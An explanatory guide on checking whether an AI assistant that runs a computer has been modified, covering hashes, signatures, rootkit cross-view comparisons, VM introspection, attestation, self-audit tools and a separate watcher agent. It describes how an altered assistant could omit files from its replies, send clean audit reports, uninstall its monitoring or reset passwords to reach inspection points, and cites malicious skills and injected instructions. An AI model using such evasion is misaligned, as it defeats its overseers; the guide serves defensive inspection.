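# Inspecting an AI assistant that runs a computer: how to tell an unmodified program from a modified one

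## The parts of the assistant, and what "modified" can mean

In an AI assistant that runs a computer, a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, running commands, sending email and clicking through applications, and ordinary software carries them out. Earlier chatbots took in text and returned text. The assistant often has its own user account, and it keeps notes that it loads in the next session. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying these systems, defines an autonomous agent as software whose language model keeps persistent state, plans over several steps, calls outside tools, and acts without a person approving each step.

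The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. By late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub. Large organisations run assistants in large numbers. Microsoft (2026) reports that its customers registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for managing agents, between May and November 2026.

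People inspect such assistants, like any software with access to money, mail and passwords, because an intruder, a departing employee, a supplier or a careless update may have changed something. They usually ask whether the program is the ordinary one or a modified one. That question is fairly clear for a spreadsheet application, which is a set of files that its publisher released. It is less clear for an assistant, because an assistant has more parts, different people control them, and several of them change in normal use.

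### What the assistant consists of

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a user's message through the parts of an AI assistant. The message asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent program, the ordinary software around the model, waits in a loop for messages and scheduled events. When the message arrives, the agent program checks that the sender may talk to the assistant. It then fetches the assistant's identity files, the relevant memory (here, where the user lives), the recent conversation, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. From these it builds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and sends everything to the model. If the model's output asks for a tool, such as a weather query, the agent program runs the tool, adds the result to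 the conversation and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a step limit.

The agent program builds a new system prompt for each event from several files, some of which change daily. An inspector who compares only the file with "prompt" in its name will therefore miss much of the model's input.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
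|---|---|---|
| Model | The neural network that produces the text and chooses the actions. Its weights are the numbers that make it up. | The developer who trained it; the company that serves it; anyone who can write to the weight files |
| Agent program | The software that feeds the model text and carries out its actions | The publisher, through updates; the machine's administrator; in some designs the assistant itself |
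| System prompt | Standing instructions | The publisher, who supplies the default text; the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the assistant; the user, through set-up questions |
| Skills | Add-ons of instructions, often with scripts, that give the assistant new abilities | The skill's author; the marketplace that distributes it; whoever installs it, including the assistant |
| Persistent state | Memory, persona and other files that survive between sessions | The assistant, every day; the user; indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant reads and stores |
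| Host machine | The operating system, accounts, passwords and network settings underneath | The administrator; the operating system's vendor; any program with enough privileges |

The assistant itself appears in three rows. Pirch and colleagues regard its ability to extend itself, either by installing a skill from a marketplace or by rewriting its own code, as the distinguishing trait of the OpenClaw generation. An inspector may therefore find that the agent program has been altered in a way its design allows, without any intruder.

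Pirch and colleagues stress that a skill is mainly a prose description of how to reach a goal. The model decides at run time which tools to call, so an unchanged skill file can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and the surrounding text. A skill can also include scripts, which are ordinary programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and some are already malicious when published. Koi Security first audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found that 341 of them, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Li and colleagues report a total of 1,184 malicious skills after the investigation widened.

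No separate part does the planning. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes planning as a capacity that emerges from the model while it runs, so there is no file of plans or rules for an inspector to open. The assistant's tendencies lie in the model's weights, and changing the weights changes them. The weights may even contain a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Many assistants also send every request over the network to a company that runs the model, and that company can replace the model without changing any files on the user's machine.

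### Hashes, signatures and reference values

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any size, so an inspector can compare two files by comparing their hashes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file, even of one bit, gives a different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a publisher lists the hash of a release, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. A mismatch does not show what changed or why. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a routine that steals passwords both change the hash, so someone has to read the files to tell which kind of change was made.

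An intruder who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash listed beside it. Digital signatures address this weakness. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but the file may still be harmful or out of date. The signature on an old release with known security holes stays valid unless the publisher revokes it. A platform can also revoke signatures to block programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) requires a trusted source to sign any agent that integrates with Windows, so that the system can block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly behaved.

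Hashes and signatures of this kind apply to files in storage. To establish which program a machine has loaded, an inspector needs remote attestation, a statement about the loaded software signed by the hardware or by a platform that controls the hardware.

Each of these checks compares the assistant with a known-good hash, text or output, which inspectors call the reference value. Until someone specifies that value, nobody can say whether the assistant has been modified. For example, when an OpenClaw-style assistant first starts, it asks the user what its name should be, what style it should write in and how it should address its owner. Its developers call this step hatching. The assistant saves the answers in text files and loads them from then on. So within minutes of installation, its files no longer all match the download, even though nothing has gone wrong. The reference value also needs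 a version and a date, because a copy that matches last month's release may not match today's.

### Three meanings of "unmodified"

People who call an assistant unmodified mean one of three things, often without noticing which.

"Unmodified" may mean identical to the published release. An inspector can then check each file against the publisher's hash or signed file and get a yes or no answer. This test suits the agent program, marketplace skills, and model weights that the developer has released. It doesn't work for a memory file, because there is no published version to compare it with.

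Or they may mean that the operator approved it. Here the reference value is a record that the operator keeps: permitted programs and versions, the agreed prompt, and the skills that somebody has reviewed. Companies have started to enforce such records automatically. In a November post about Intune, its device-management service, Microsoft (2026) describes a policy, in public preview, that lets administrators mark a Windows device as noncompliant if it runs an agent on their list of unsanctioned software, and then block the device from company resources. The policy lists what the company forbids, so an agent's absence from the list does not mean that the company has approved it. The policy also recognises an application by its MSI product code, an identifier that the publisher writes into an installer package. This code is not derived from the package's contents, so an altered copy can carry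 the same code as the original.

The remaining meaning is that the assistant behaves as described. The reference value may be documentation, a stated policy, or recorded outputs. Users care about this meaning, and it is the hardest to check. Steinder and Franke contrast an agent with a classical program, which is deterministic and can be studied completely from its binary file. An agent given identical inputs produces a range of behaviours. A behavioural test therefore gives a probability with an error rate, and an assistant that passes a hundred times may still fail the next time. The system prompt does not guarantee behaviour either. Pirch and colleagues note that the security guidance in these instruction files works only through the model, and that later text can override it.

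The meanings come apart easily, as four hypothetical cases show.

| Case | Identical to the published release? | Approved by the operator? | Behaves as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untouched copy of an assistant that the company forbids | Yes | No | Yes |
| A standard release to which the company has added its own prompt and three of its own skills | No | Yes | Yes |
| An approved marketplace skill, installed exactly as its author published it, that sends passwords to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
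| An assistant whose model supplier has substituted a cheaper model under the same name | Program yes, model no | No | Perhaps, on easy tasks |

The malicious skill is the difficult case because its reference copy was harmful from the start, so every hash matches and the operator's records are in order.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

A public case shows why it matters who holds the reference value. Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X, does not operate a desktop, but like the assistants above it works from a system prompt. According to xAI, someone modified that prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists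 some of these questions: how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary history, and a wrestling match. When users pointed out that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to South Africa.

Users and reporters found the change from Grok's behaviour alone. They could see that it was not answering the questions it was asked, but they had no approved prompt to compare with the live one. Grok's own replies did not help because they conflicted. When CNBC asked whether it had instructions to promote the claim, the reply was no, but several other replies described an instruction to treat the claim as real.

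xAI could look at the prompt itself. In its statement it said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that this violated its internal policies, and that whoever made the edit had circumvented the company's review process. It restored the earlier prompt. It did not say what had happened to the people involved. Nor was this the first such explanation: in February 2025 Grok had briefly suppressed sources which said that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change.

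After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on prompt edits, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI then published the prompts. This gave outsiders a useful reference value for one part of the system, since anyone can now read what xAI says it tells the model. But outsiders can read only the published copy, not the prompt in use on xAI's servers, and by xAI's own account the May edit got past people who could see both.

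The prompt is only one part of the assistant. The Decoder points to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspects further training of the model or adjustments to its output probabilities, but it infers this from Grok's behaviour, and the evidence can't distinguish between the two. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls too.

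### An assistant inside Windows

Inspectors have to work out early on whether the assistant or the person took an action. If both act under the same account, the machine's records may not show which of them did. Microsoft has built support for assistants into Windows, and its design bears on this problem.

Microsoft's answer, set out in October 2025 with a preview feature called Copilot Actions, was to give the assistant its own account. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent works under a separate account in an agent workspace, a contained space that in the first preview was a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Apps available to all users are also available there by default. The agent can request access to six common folders of the user's personal files, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The feature is off until an administrator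 turns it on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the device.

Under the same document's logging principles, agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". In a tamper-evident log, later alterations can be detected. Commonly, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an edit in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. Such a log would be very useful to someone judging an assistant after the fact. However, the wording is only "should", and the document, which Microsoft last updated in December 2025, still describes a preview.

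Microsoft has since developed the separate identity further. Its *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an agent ID distinct from the user's, for auditing what the agent does, and its *Preparing for what's next* (2025) said that administrators would be able to observe agent accounts with their usual event-log tools. In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which confine an agent to the files and network addresses that a policy allows. In the version called session isolation, the agent runs under a distinct user account and Windows attributes everything in the container to that identity, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) announced on 7 October that MXC was generally available and that Windows would "soon" use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to help distinguish agent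 activity from user activity.

Cloud machines are further along in distinguishing the assistant from its user. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available by June 2026, runs the assistant on a rented virtual PC instead of the user's own. *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that each agent has its own Entra identity, which it proves with cryptographic credentials, and that the audit logs separate agent activity from human activity.

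On a local PC, an inspector still has to find out which arrangement is in use. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes agents that run inside the user's own session, where Windows can tag the processes they start. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French report on the October release, MXC's activity reports exist only for process containers on Windows, which are light containers that run within the user's environment. For session containers, which have a separate account and desktop, the inspector has to rely on ordinary event logs, which an intruder with administrator rights can clear.

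The tamper-evident log still seems to be only a principle. The June 2026 announcement promises "full auditability" for session isolation but does not mention tamper evidence. An inspector should assume a Windows machine has no such log unless the documentation for its version describes one.

### An invented office assistant

In this invented example, a firm of thirty people uses an assistant that reads a shared mailbox, files invoices and books meetings. The assistant runs under its own account on a computer that the firm owns. The agent program is open source, and its publisher signs every release. The firm's administrator wrote the system prompt, which is about two pages long, and keeps the approved copy elsewhere. The assistant has 14 skills, 11 from a public marketplace and 3 that the administrator wrote. It keeps notes about suppliers, staff and their preferences in a memory file. The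 model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, but an outside company runs it for the firm. The agent program sends each request to that company over the network.

A contractor who had access to the computer has just left, and the administrator wants to know whether the assistant is still the one the firm approved. The administrator can compare the agent program with a signed release, and can compare the prompt and the three in-house skills with saved copies, provided the contractor could not reach those too. The 11 marketplace skills have published versions, but a match would show only that the firm has what the developers uploaded, and the administrator read only a few of these skills before installing them all.

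The assistant adds to its memory file every working day, so nobody has approved the file's current contents, and a hash from last week won't match. The administrator can do little except compare the file with a backup and read the new lines to check for planted instructions. The model's weight files are public and easy to hash, but the administrator can't inspect the copy that answers the firm's requests, because it is on the supplier's servers and returns only text.

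## Choosing a position the assistant does not control

To check the office assistant, the administrator would probably sit down at its computer, list the files in its folder, look at the running programs and open the logs. Each step uses software on the computer being inspected. If someone has altered that software, it can leave out a file or a running program, and the administrator will see nothing unusual.

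Intruders have long used programs called rootkits to hide their files and activity from the operating system's own tools. A request to list a folder passes from the listing command to a system library, then to the kernel (the core of the operating system, with full control of the machine), then to the file system and the disk. The file names come back by the same route, and a rootkit can remove some of them at any layer. *Strider GhostBuster* (2004), a report on a Microsoft Research tool, quotes an internet saying that "it's all over" once someone can make the Windows dir command, which lists a folder, give false results. A later paper on the same tool, *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005), examined ten Windows programs that hid files and found six different techniques among them.

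An AI assistant adds another layer, the model. When the administrator asks for a list of files, the model writes the reply from the listing command's output. One extra line in the system prompt could tell the model to leave out a certain folder. The reply would then be wrong even though the command and the operating system worked correctly.

How much an altered assistant can falsify depends on its privileges. Under an ordinary account it can falsify its own replies and any file it has permission to write, but it can't change the kernel. With administrator rights it can replace the listing command, load a driver and edit the logs. Before relying on any tool on the assistant's machine, the inspector should therefore check the operator's records to find out which rights the assistant has, because the machine's own answer may be false.

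### Inside a virtual environment

Inspection is hardest for a user working inside an environment that the assistant runs, such as a rented virtual PC in a window on the user's own screen or a simulated room in a headset. Everything the user sees there comes from the system under inspection, including the file browser, the settings, the clock and the help pages.

A modified system can display an "About" panel with the same version number and green tick as an unmodified one, along with the approved hash from the publisher's website. If the user looks up that hash in a browser inside the environment, the environment can change the digits on the page because it draws the browser too. Running more tools inside doesn't help much, since the same system runs them all.

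The user needs something the system doesn't control, such as a phone with its own network connection, a printed copy of the hash or a wristwatch. A phone can fetch the genuine reference hash, but the hash of the running system still comes from the system itself. To get that hash independently, an inspector has to read the system's disk or memory from the machine that hosts it. If the PC is rented, that machine belongs to the provider. A customer may be able to export a copy of the virtual disk, but will usually need the provider's help to read the memory.

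### Ranking the inspector's positions

The table lists positions by how much a modified assistant can influence what the inspector sees, from most to least.

| Position | What the inspector can see | What stays out of sight | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | Its own account of its files, version and actions | Anything it omits or gets wrong | Every part of the assistant |
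| Running tools inside its system | Files, processes, accounts and logs, as the operating system presents them | Whatever an altered operating system filters out | The operating system and the tools |
| Reading the machine from the layer that hosts it | Memory, processor state and disk while the machine runs | A model on a supplier's servers | The host's software, and everyone who can log in to the host |
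| Reading the disk with the system switched off | Every stored file, hidden or not | Programs that exist only in memory; a remote model | The computer that reads the disk, and the disk's built-in software |
| Checking hardware-signed evidence (remote attestation) | Hashes of the software that the machine loaded | Files that it never loaded; in the simplest schemes, changes after loading | The chip's maker and its secret keys |

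A position that is hard to tamper with may still give a poor view. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off for software that watches for break-ins. A monitor on the watched machine has an excellent view, but an intruder who takes over the machine can blind it or make it give misleading results. A monitor on the network is much harder to attack, but its operator has to guess from the traffic what is happening inside the machine. The office's router, for instance, could show that the assistant had started contacting an unfamiliar server every night, but it would show little of what the assistant sent there, because most traffic is encrypted.

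The assistant may also control a position that looks independent. The office assistant, for example, reads a shared mailbox. If the firm's hosting provider or backup service sends password-reset links to that mailbox, an altered assistant could reset the password and log in to the place the administrator planned to inspect it from. Before choosing a position, an inspector should work out what each password, key and mailbox within the assistant's reach opens, and whether any of them gives access to the place where the firm keeps its approved hashes.

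### Comparing the inside view with an outside view

Wang and colleagues built GhostBuster to detect rootkits by the files they hide. It lists the same files twice, once through the ordinary Windows commands and once by a route that the rootkit doesn't control, and then compares the lists. They call this a cross-view diff. It doesn't need a sample of the rootkit, or a known-good copy of the machine, since both lists describe the machine as it is now. Legitimate programs rarely hide files, so there are few false alarms.

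The quick version runs entirely inside Windows. It compares the ordinary file listing with a direct reading of the Master File Table, Windows' index of the files on the disk. It found the hidden files of all ten programs and raised no false alarms on the eight machines where the team measured its performance. On seven of them it took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes. But a rootkit with enough privileges can also interfere with the direct reading, so the team built another version that starts the computer from a clean CD. The suspect system can't filter the results because it isn't running. Starting from the CD typically added one and a half to three minutes.

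Switching the system off erases its memory, so this method can't show which programs were running. To find hidden processes, Wang and colleagues deliberately crashed Windows, which made it write its memory to a file, and then searched the file. They warn that a future rootkit could intercept the crash and remove its own traces before the file is written. They also list hiding places that the comparison does not cover, such as the computer's start-up chip, the video card's memory, and code injected into a legitimate running program.

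An intruder can avoid a cross-view diff by leaving everything in plain sight. As the 2004 report put it, "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." An inspector can close off this option by adding another check. Wang and colleagues infected a machine with Hacker Defender, a popular rootkit at the time, and ran a commercial virus scanner on it. The scanner's database included Hacker Defender, but the scanner found nothing because the rootkit hid its files from it. When the team loaded GhostBuster into the scanner's process, the hidden entries showed up. With both checks in place, the comparison catches a rootkit that hides from the scanner, and the virus database catches one that doesn't. The same pairing works on an assistant. A planted skill that hides will show up as a difference between the two lists, and one that doesn't hide will be missing from the operator's record of approved skills.

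### A worked example: 412 files and 415

Suppose the administrator asks the office assistant which files are in its program folder, and it lists 412. A language model may shorten or garble a long list without any tampering, so the administrator first needs the raw output of the listing command. The administrator logs in under a separate account, runs the command with options that include hidden files and subfolders, and saves the output to a USB stick. This list also has 412 names.

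The administrator then cuts the power, because an ordinary shutdown would let the suspect system run more programs and remove traces. A clean computer reads the disk in read-only mode, with the recovery key if the firm encrypts its disks, and lists 415 files in the same folder. The three extra files are a log, a temporary file and a short script in the folder of a marketplace skill. According to the dates on the disk, the log and the temporary file appeared a few minutes after 10:02, and the script appeared eleven days earlier, when the contractor still had access.

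Finding three extra files is not alarming in itself, but each one needs an explanation. When Wang and colleagues compared inside and outside scans of eight machines, seven machines showed at most two false alarms, mostly logs and temporary files that Windows or other programs had written between the two scans. The eighth showed seven false alarms, which fell to two when the team switched off one background service. The log and the temporary file fit the usual pattern, but the script already existed at 10:02, so a correct listing should have included it.

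A listing might omit a file for innocent reasons. The account that ran the command may not have had permission to open that folder, or a software bug may have produced a file name too long for the command to handle. The administrator can test both explanations on a clean machine with a copy of the disk. The dates on the disk are weak evidence, because a program with enough rights can set them to anything. The administrator should therefore read all three files, not only the one with the suspicious date.

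If the script still has no explanation, something on the machine removed it from the list. Both the assistant's reply and the administrator's command left it out, which points to the operating system or the listing tool. If the command had shown 415 files and only the assistant's reply had shown 412, the likely causes would have been the model, its prompt or the agent program, or a mistake by the model. Because the operating system is under suspicion, the administrator can't rely on anything else the machine displays, and it is safer to reinstall the operating system from known-good copies than to delete the script and keep using the machine.

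Equal file counts would not have shown that the machine was unmodified. A rootkit can show a file's original contents to anyone who reads it, even as the machine runs an altered version. The administrator should compute a hash of every file in both scans and compare the hashes as well as the names.

The test is less prone to false alarms when the assistant runs in a virtual machine. Wang and colleagues listed the files inside an infected one, shut it down and read its virtual disk from the host. The comparison revealed every hidden file and produced no false alarms, because both scans covered exactly the same disk image. An administrator who found three extra files this way could less easily attribute the log and the temporary file to normal background activity.

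### Reading a running machine from its host

Garfinkel and Rosenblum developed a way to inspect a virtual machine while it is running, which they named virtual machine introspection. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and presents each one with what looks like a real computer. It can access all of a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and storage, while programs inside the virtual machine can't reach the hypervisor unless it has a flaw. It can also intercept certain operations, such as an attempt to write to protected memory, and pause the machine.

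From the host, a virtual machine's memory is a long sequence of numbers, with no labels showing where one program ends and the next begins. To interpret it, an inspector needs to know how the operating system inside arranges its records. Garfinkel and Rosenblum built their prototype, Livewire, by modifying VMware Workstation, a commercial hypervisor, and adapting a tool for analysing Linux crashes to interpret the memory.

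One of Livewire's six modules, the "lie detector", applies the inside-outside comparison to a live machine. It runs ordinary commands inside the virtual machine, such as the one that lists processes, then reads the same information directly from the kernel's memory and raises an alarm if the two differ. It worked especially well against the rootkits the researchers tested, because all of them could hide processes. The short delay between the two readings caused no false alarms. Another module made sensitive parts of the kernel's memory read-only from outside, and it blocked every kernel backdoor the researchers tried to install.

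The host is a particularly useful position because an inspector there could in principle read the finished system prompt in memory as the agent program sends it to the model, regardless of what the files on disk contain.

This position also has weak points. An intruder inside the virtual machine can rearrange the kernel's records so that the translation no longer fits. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe rootkits that switch the kernel to a second copy of an important table while the checking tool keeps examining the old one. Livewire locks some of these structures in place, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many others remain unprotected. They also advise treating all data from the inspected machine as potentially harmful, because a malformed record could crash or take over the monitoring program. The same advice now applies to an inspector who uses a language model to read an assistant's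 memory files, because an intruder may have written them and may have included instructions for the inspector's model.

The method depends on trusting the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor deserves more trust than an ordinary operating system because it is much smaller, citing examples of around 30,000 lines of code. They concede that VMware's code is secret, so outsiders can't verify security claims about it.

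### What an inspector can learn from inside alone

Sometimes the inspector has no access to the host or the disk and has to work from inside. From there, the inspector can test whether there is a host at all. Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered this problem for an intruder who wants to know whether someone is watching from the host. They concluded that a hypervisor is almost impossible to hide, because reading a disk, using a device or executing certain processor instructions takes a different amount of time, relative to other operations, than on a bare machine. An inspector can measure the same differences.

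The result is hard to use, though. The hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's clock and can adjust it, so the inspector needs a clock outside the system and a baseline from identical hardware. It is also normal for an assistant to run in a virtual machine, so proof that a host exists does not show that anyone has modified anything. The test is informative mainly when the operator's records describe a physical computer and the timings indicate a virtual one.

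Timing can also help to check the software itself. Simply asking a system for a hash of its code is useless, because an altered system can keep a clean copy of the original and compute the hash from that. But it takes extra work to consult the clean copy while running the altered one, and extra work takes time. This is the idea behind software-only attestation. SWATT, a scheme from 2004, applied it to embedded devices, which are small computers inside other equipment. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), extended it to ordinary PCs. Their protocol has four steps:

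1. A trusted computer notes the time, t₁, and sends the inspected one a random number.
2. The inspected computer runs a small routine that uses this number to compute a checksum over the routine's own code. The random number prevents it from preparing the answer in advance.
3. The trusted computer notes the time when the checksum arrives, t₂. The inspection fails if the checksum is wrong or if t₂ − t₁ is greater than a fixed limit Δt.
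4. If the checksum was correct and on time, the routine computes a hash of the program that the inspector cares about, sends it back and starts that program.

On an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor, Seshadri and colleagues used this to build a rootkit detector that caught every publicly known rootkit for the 2.6 series of the Linux kernel. The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The inspector must know the exact processor model, its clock speed and the delay of its memory. The inspected computer must have a single processor that runs one thread at a time, and nobody may have altered its hardware. It must not communicate with any other machine during the test, because a faster helper could compute the checksum for it, so Seshadri and colleagues connect the inspecting and inspected computers directly with a cable. They also acknowledge that nobody has proved their routine is the fastest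 possible. Anyone who wrote a faster version could use the time saved to forge the answer.

Critics attacked these conditions almost immediately. *Pioneer* dismisses the possibility that a hypervisor sits underneath the routine. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post from the month of the paper's presentation, calls its reasons unfounded and cites VMware's existing product as proof that the scheme is vulnerable. *Conqueror*, in which Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi present a later scheme of the same type, also lists attackers with a hypervisor among the cases that Pioneer leaves out. It adds that researchers have defeated Pioneer by exploiting the processor's record of where code sits in memory, so that the processor executes one copy of the code while the checksum covers another.

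Gardner, Garera and Rubin, in *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software* (2007), tested the method independently. They wanted a poll worker to be able to check a voting machine with a clock on election morning. In the original Pioneer, a forged checksum takes only about 0.6 milliseconds longer than a genuine one, which no person could notice. They raised the number of rounds from 2.5 million to 8.3 billion, and the best known attack then ran about 3 seconds slower. But a genuine checksum now took 31 minutes, so the poll worker would have to detect a difference of about 0.16 per cent on every machine before every election. They judged this impractical. They also expect the attack to improve, because newer processors do more work in parallel, which makes it harder to guarantee that only one version of the routine runs at top speed.

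SWATT and related schemes for embedded devices met similar objections. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009) describes two generic attacks on such schemes and tries them on real sensors. SWATT's designers contested some of these findings, but that dispute is about particular devices and implementations. The main obstacle for an inspector here is that an assistant's computer breaks several of Pioneer's conditions. The assistant typically runs on a processor with many cores, under a hypervisor or on a machine whose exact timing nobody has recorded, and it needs a network connection to reach its model. The approach fits better where the checker is physically close and the device is simple. *SCAtt-man* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, 2023), for example, has the user's phone check a smart speaker by sound, and was tried with 20 people.

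### Assistants that audit themselves

Many operators will rely on a check that runs from the weakest positions in the table, because it comes with the assistant or an add-on. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security package for OpenClaw that includes such a check. A skill has OpenClaw schedule a daily inspection of its own machine. The inspection looks for unusual processes, unexpected network connections, unauthorised changes to folders and differences from a saved configuration, and OpenClaw sends the administrator a report. A plugin, which is code that runs inside the agent program, keeps hashes of the main settings file, the instruction file and the persona file, and flags any change to them. The package can also search OpenClaw's logs. In one scan of 228 events, it found a message that told the assistant to forget its security restrictions and open a private key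 file.

Such an audit is good at finding faults that nobody is trying to hide. In one example, it scored the installation 83 out of 100 and flagged a network setting that might expose the assistant to other machines. It can also catch weak file permissions, plain-text passwords, a settings file that a careless update has overwritten, and a badly written malicious skill.

The audit is much weaker against a deliberate alteration, because the assistant starts it, runs it and delivers the report. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single malicious instruction could make OpenClaw uninstall its own protection, because skills and plugins are ordinary components. An altered assistant could also leave the audit in place and send a clean report every morning. If it can write to the saved hashes, it can update them whenever it changes a file.

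Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper against 140 attacks in seven categories, and it defended successfully against 85 to 90 per cent in each, including 18 of the 20 attacks that tampered with configuration files. Every test began with a clean installation, so these figures measure how often a working ClawKeeper stops an attack. They do not measure how often its audit would expose an assistant that someone had already altered, which is what an inspector wants to know.

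How much a clean report should reassure the administrator depends on whether the contractor's change could also control the audit. Suppose the administrator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the contractor changed something, and that the audit would catch nine such changes out of ten. If an unmodified assistant always passes, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If the change also controls the audit, a modified assistant passes just as reliably, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. A report of a fault is worth following up in either case.

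Liu and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, which they rate as the safest part of their package. A second OpenClaw, the Watcher, only supervises the first, which does the user's work. The Watcher receives a live record of the working assistant's session and can have that assistant stop and ask the user before a risky action. Because the Watcher runs as a separate process, an instruction to the working assistant can't uninstall it. It isn't fully independent, though. In the standard installation, the working assistant sets up the Watcher by following a file of instructions, and plugins inside the working assistant supply the session record, so a modified assistant could supply a harmless-looking one. If both run on one computer, an intruder with administrator rights can reach both.

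An administrator can repair much of this by installing the Watcher by hand on another machine and comparing its record with one that the assistant doesn't produce. That could be the router's log or the model supplier's count of requests. If the assistant has no administrator rights, the activity records kept by the operating system's kernel would also work. If the supplier billed for 900 requests on a day when the Watcher recorded 600, someone needs to find out where the other 300 came from.

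## Checking the stored program against its published release

If the office assistant's two file lists had agreed, with 412 files in each, the administrator would know which files were on the disk, but not whether they were the files that the publisher released and the firm approved. To find out, the administrator lists every part of the assistant, gets reference values from a source that the assistant's machine can't influence, compares hashes, checks signatures and then reads the code. Reading comes last because it is slow and each earlier step leaves less to read. The administrator works on the clean computer, with a copy of the disk.

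### Listing the parts

Several things that affect the assistant's behaviour are stored outside the program folder. The operating system keeps the scheduled task that starts the assistant each morning, and a settings file in the user account may hold the address of the model supplier. Anyone who changes that address can send every request to a different model without touching the program. The inventory therefore has to cover the agent program, the third-party packages it loads, prompt files, skills, plugins, settings, scheduled tasks, and the model's name and version.

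Some publishers supply part of this list as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable record of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners abroad set out what an SBOM should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the document replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to AI software too.

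An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) leaves out some parts of an AI system, such as weights and training data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these parts, in seven groups ranging from datasets to hardware. The entries most useful to an inspector are the model file's hash and the name of the hash algorithm. The guidelines are voluntary, and a supplier who has no access to the model file may enter the hash as "unknown". The working group also warns that a bill of materials does not by itself make a supply chain secure.

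In practice these records are incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each bill out of 100 by counting the fields it could fill, whether or not the entries are accurate, and the mean score was 54.31. Every bill had all the required fields, but those mostly describe the bill itself, such as its serial number. The section on the model's limits, evaluation and intended use was on average 19.5 per cent complete, and about 39 per cent of the bills named a dataset.

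None of this covers a system prompt or a memory file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add prompts, the initial contents of memory, and the outside tool servers that can add text to the model's input. The proposal has no tools or ratified standard. Even if it succeeds, customers would have to rely on the supplier's own statement about a model on the supplier's servers, because they have no file to hash. For now, the administrator has to write most of the inventory by hand, and should do so on the day the firm approves the assistant, when there is less reason to doubt what is on the disk.

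### Getting the reference values

The administrator takes the approved version number from the firm's records, because the assistant's own version display may be wrong, and downloads that release again on the clean computer. Publishers usually sign the release archive rather than each installed file, so the administrator checks the signature on the archive, unpacks the archive and hashes every file inside, making a list of hashes to compare with the disk.

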